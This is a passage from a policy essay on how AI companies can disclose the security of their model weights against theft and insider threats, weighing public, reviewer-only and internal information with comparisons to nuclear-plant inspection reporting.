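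| Date and scope of the last outside test | Public | Readers can see whether the evidence is recent and what it leaves out |
| Share of the test's findings that the company has fixed | Public (disputed) | It shows whether the company acts on bad news |
| Number of insider incidents | Public (disputed) | It shows that the threat is real and whether the company detects it |
| Known gaps that the company hasn't fixed | Reviewers | A thief could use them at once |
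| Test results for each method of attack | Reviewers | They show a thief which methods work |
| Network design | Reviewers, on the company's premises (disputed) | It would help thieves plan and might let rivals copy original work |
| Alert rules | Company only | An insider could stay just below them |
| Location of decoy files | Company only | A decoy is useless once a thief can recognise it |
| Names of investigators and of people under investigation | Company only | Spies could put pressure on the investigators, and the suspects may be innocent |

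Companies with weak defences will worry about publishing the **security level reached**, because a criminal group may see an opportunity if a developer announces that it has reached only SL2. But a capable group can test the defences without that announcement, whereas customers and legislators can't. A reasonable compromise would give the company a fixed period to improve before the reviewer's conclusion becomes public. A year should be long enough for a company that starts at SL2, since RAND estimates that reaching SL3 takes six to 12 months.

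Publishing which **groups of people** a programme covers can reveal a gap. If a company says its programme doesn't cover its cloud provider's staff, a spy may approach those staff first. But a capable spy would probably consider them anyway, and a clear list would prevent disputes like the one over Anthropic's ASL-3 standard. The company should name groups of people, not particular buildings or systems.

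Companies could report the **number of people with access** in bands that follow the caps RAND suggests for SL3: up to 20 people, 21 to 50, 51 to 100, and more than 100. Readers could then see whether a company keeps to the cap of 20 for people who can copy the weights. An exact number would add little, and frequent updates to it could reveal when someone joined or left. A small start-up might need a wider band, such as "up to 50", if most of its engineers are easy to identify.

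The **share of findings fixed** can mislead. A company that has fixed 19 of 20 findings can report 95 per cent, but the remaining one might be the only one that gives access to the weights. The NRC deals with this by grading each finding from green, for very low significance, to red. An AI company could likewise publish how many of its unfixed findings are serious and how long the oldest has been open. A thief would learn that a serious weakness exists, but not where it is. If that seems too risky, the company could delay publishing the figures.

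**Incident counts** are easy to misread. Suppose a company reports two insider incidents one year and nine the next, after installing better monitoring. Its security may have improved, but journalists will probably report that it got worse. The company should therefore say what it counts as an incident and whether it has changed how it looks for them. If the numbers are very small, publishing a total for several years would protect the people involved.

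Without the network design, a reviewer wouldn't know how the parts connect and could miss a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, which is one of the familiar mistakes that RAND lists. Some security staff would want to withhold the design because a reviewer might lose it or have it stolen, but having the reviewer read it on the company's premises removes much of that risk. The company can withhold its alert rules because a reviewer can test an alert without knowing its threshold.

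Rivals would gain little from the public items, because they can't build anything from a date, a job title or a percentage. But their sales teams might quote a low percentage to customers.

### One statement at three levels of detail

Suppose a company publishes this sentence: "We take insider risk seriously and have robust measures in place to protect our models." An attacker would learn nothing from it, but a regulator couldn't check it, because nobody could say what would make it false.

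The company could replace it with a general description:

"Our insider-threat programme covers employees, executives and contractors, but not our cloud provider's staff. Our head of security runs it, and a board committee reviews it twice a year."

A regulator could now check several facts. If contractors are exempt or the committee has never met, the statement is false. The regulator would also know to ask who monitors the cloud provider's staff. An attacker might notice the same exception, but a competent attacker would already have thought of the cloud provider.

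A second version adds some measurements:

"Between 21 and 50 people can copy the weights of our most capable model, and every copy needs two approvals. In March, an outside firm spent four weeks testing whether an employee could take the weights. It found 12 problems, two of them serious. We have fixed both serious problems and nine of the others, and the firm has retested them."

The regulator could compare the company with others, ask why more than 20 people need to make copies, and check next year whether the company has fixed the remaining weakness. The attacker would learn that recruiting one employee may not be enough and that a minor weakness remains somewhere. This might deter some attackers.

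The third version gives the working details:

"The 34 people who can copy the weights all work in our infrastructure team. We get an alert when someone moves more than 300 megabytes in a day. The remaining problem is that our backup server takes a day to record who has copied a file."

This would help a regulator decide whom to interview and which server to examine. It would help a thief much more, because it identifies the team to recruit from, the amount to take each day and a backup server that gives a day's head start. The company had graded the server problem as minor, but describing it alongside the other two facts is still dangerous.

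The company should publish the first two versions together and show the third, without the alert threshold, to a reviewer. Writing the second version may also be useful in itself, because the company has to count who can copy the weights to fill in the numbers. A company that has never done this may find the answer uncomfortable.

### Publishing after a delay

Some information is dangerous only for a while. Under the plan Reyes recommended, the NRC would normally publish its letter soon after an inspection. But if inspectors found a weakness that an attacker could exploit and the plant had only temporary protection, the NRC wouldn't disclose the inspection until it had verified a permanent repair.

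If publication has to wait for a repair, a company could avoid publishing by never making the repair. A deadline would prevent this. For example, a company could describe a weakness in general terms once it has fixed and retested it. If it hasn't done both within six months, it would have to report that one serious finding is still open, without saying what it is.

A weakness may still be unsafe to describe after one company has repaired it. Reyes quoted NRC guidance against releasing information about most weaknesses even after a plant had corrected them, because another plant might unknowingly have the same weakness. AI developers face this problem when they use the same chips, cloud services or security software. The company that finds a weakness should privately warn the supplier and the other developers, and publish nothing until they have had time to repair it.

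Delaying publication can also protect commercial information. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company could tell auditors and regulators how an internal model is related to its public ones, then tell the public a short time later. A company could do the same with a new security design if describing it early would reveal what its researchers are working on.

The delay should be the same every time. If a company usually publishes test results within a month but publishes nothing after one test, readers, including attackers, will guess that the test went badly. A company that always waits six months avoids giving this signal.

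Companies have less reason to delay publishing the security level they aim for, the groups their insider-threat programmes cover or their rules for searching employees' messages. Waiting doesn't make these details safer to publish, and employees and customers need to know what applies now.

### Publishing totals for the whole industry

Developers could also give their figures to a trusted body, such as a regulator or the Frontier Model Forum, which would publish only the totals. This would remove one commercial objection to reporting incidents, since an honest company wouldn't look worse than a rival that said nothing.

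Totals can also show where an industry is weak. The NRC's figures show that nuclear plants have more trouble with cybersecurity than with training their guards. An AI regulator might similarly report that reviewers found 30 serious problems at six developers, 18 of which involved contractors' access. Researchers and companies would then know to concentrate on contractors' access. Attackers would also learn that it was a common weakness, but not which companies had the problems or what exactly they were.

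The main weakness of totals is that they hide the differences people most want to know about. Thirty problems across six developers could mean five at each, or 25 at one and one at each of the others. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2008) made this objection to the NRC's reports, asking what someone living near the Indian Point nuclear plant could learn from a report that didn't name the plant. A customer choosing between two AI companies would be in a similar position.

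Totals also hide very little when only a few organisations contribute. The NRC reported three violations in 2025, all concerning access control, at the two plants that process highly enriched uranium. Each plant knows how many were its own, so it can subtract to find the other's number. If six AI developers contributed to a total, each could calculate only the combined figure for the other five. But if five also published their own figures, anyone could work out the sixth.

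The body that collects the figures could reduce both problems by naming the companies that took part and those that refused, and by publishing the spread of results as well as the total. It could report, for example, that "four companies had no serious problems open after six months, and two had at least one". The public would then know that at least two companies had fallen behind, and customers could ask each of the six whether it was one of them.
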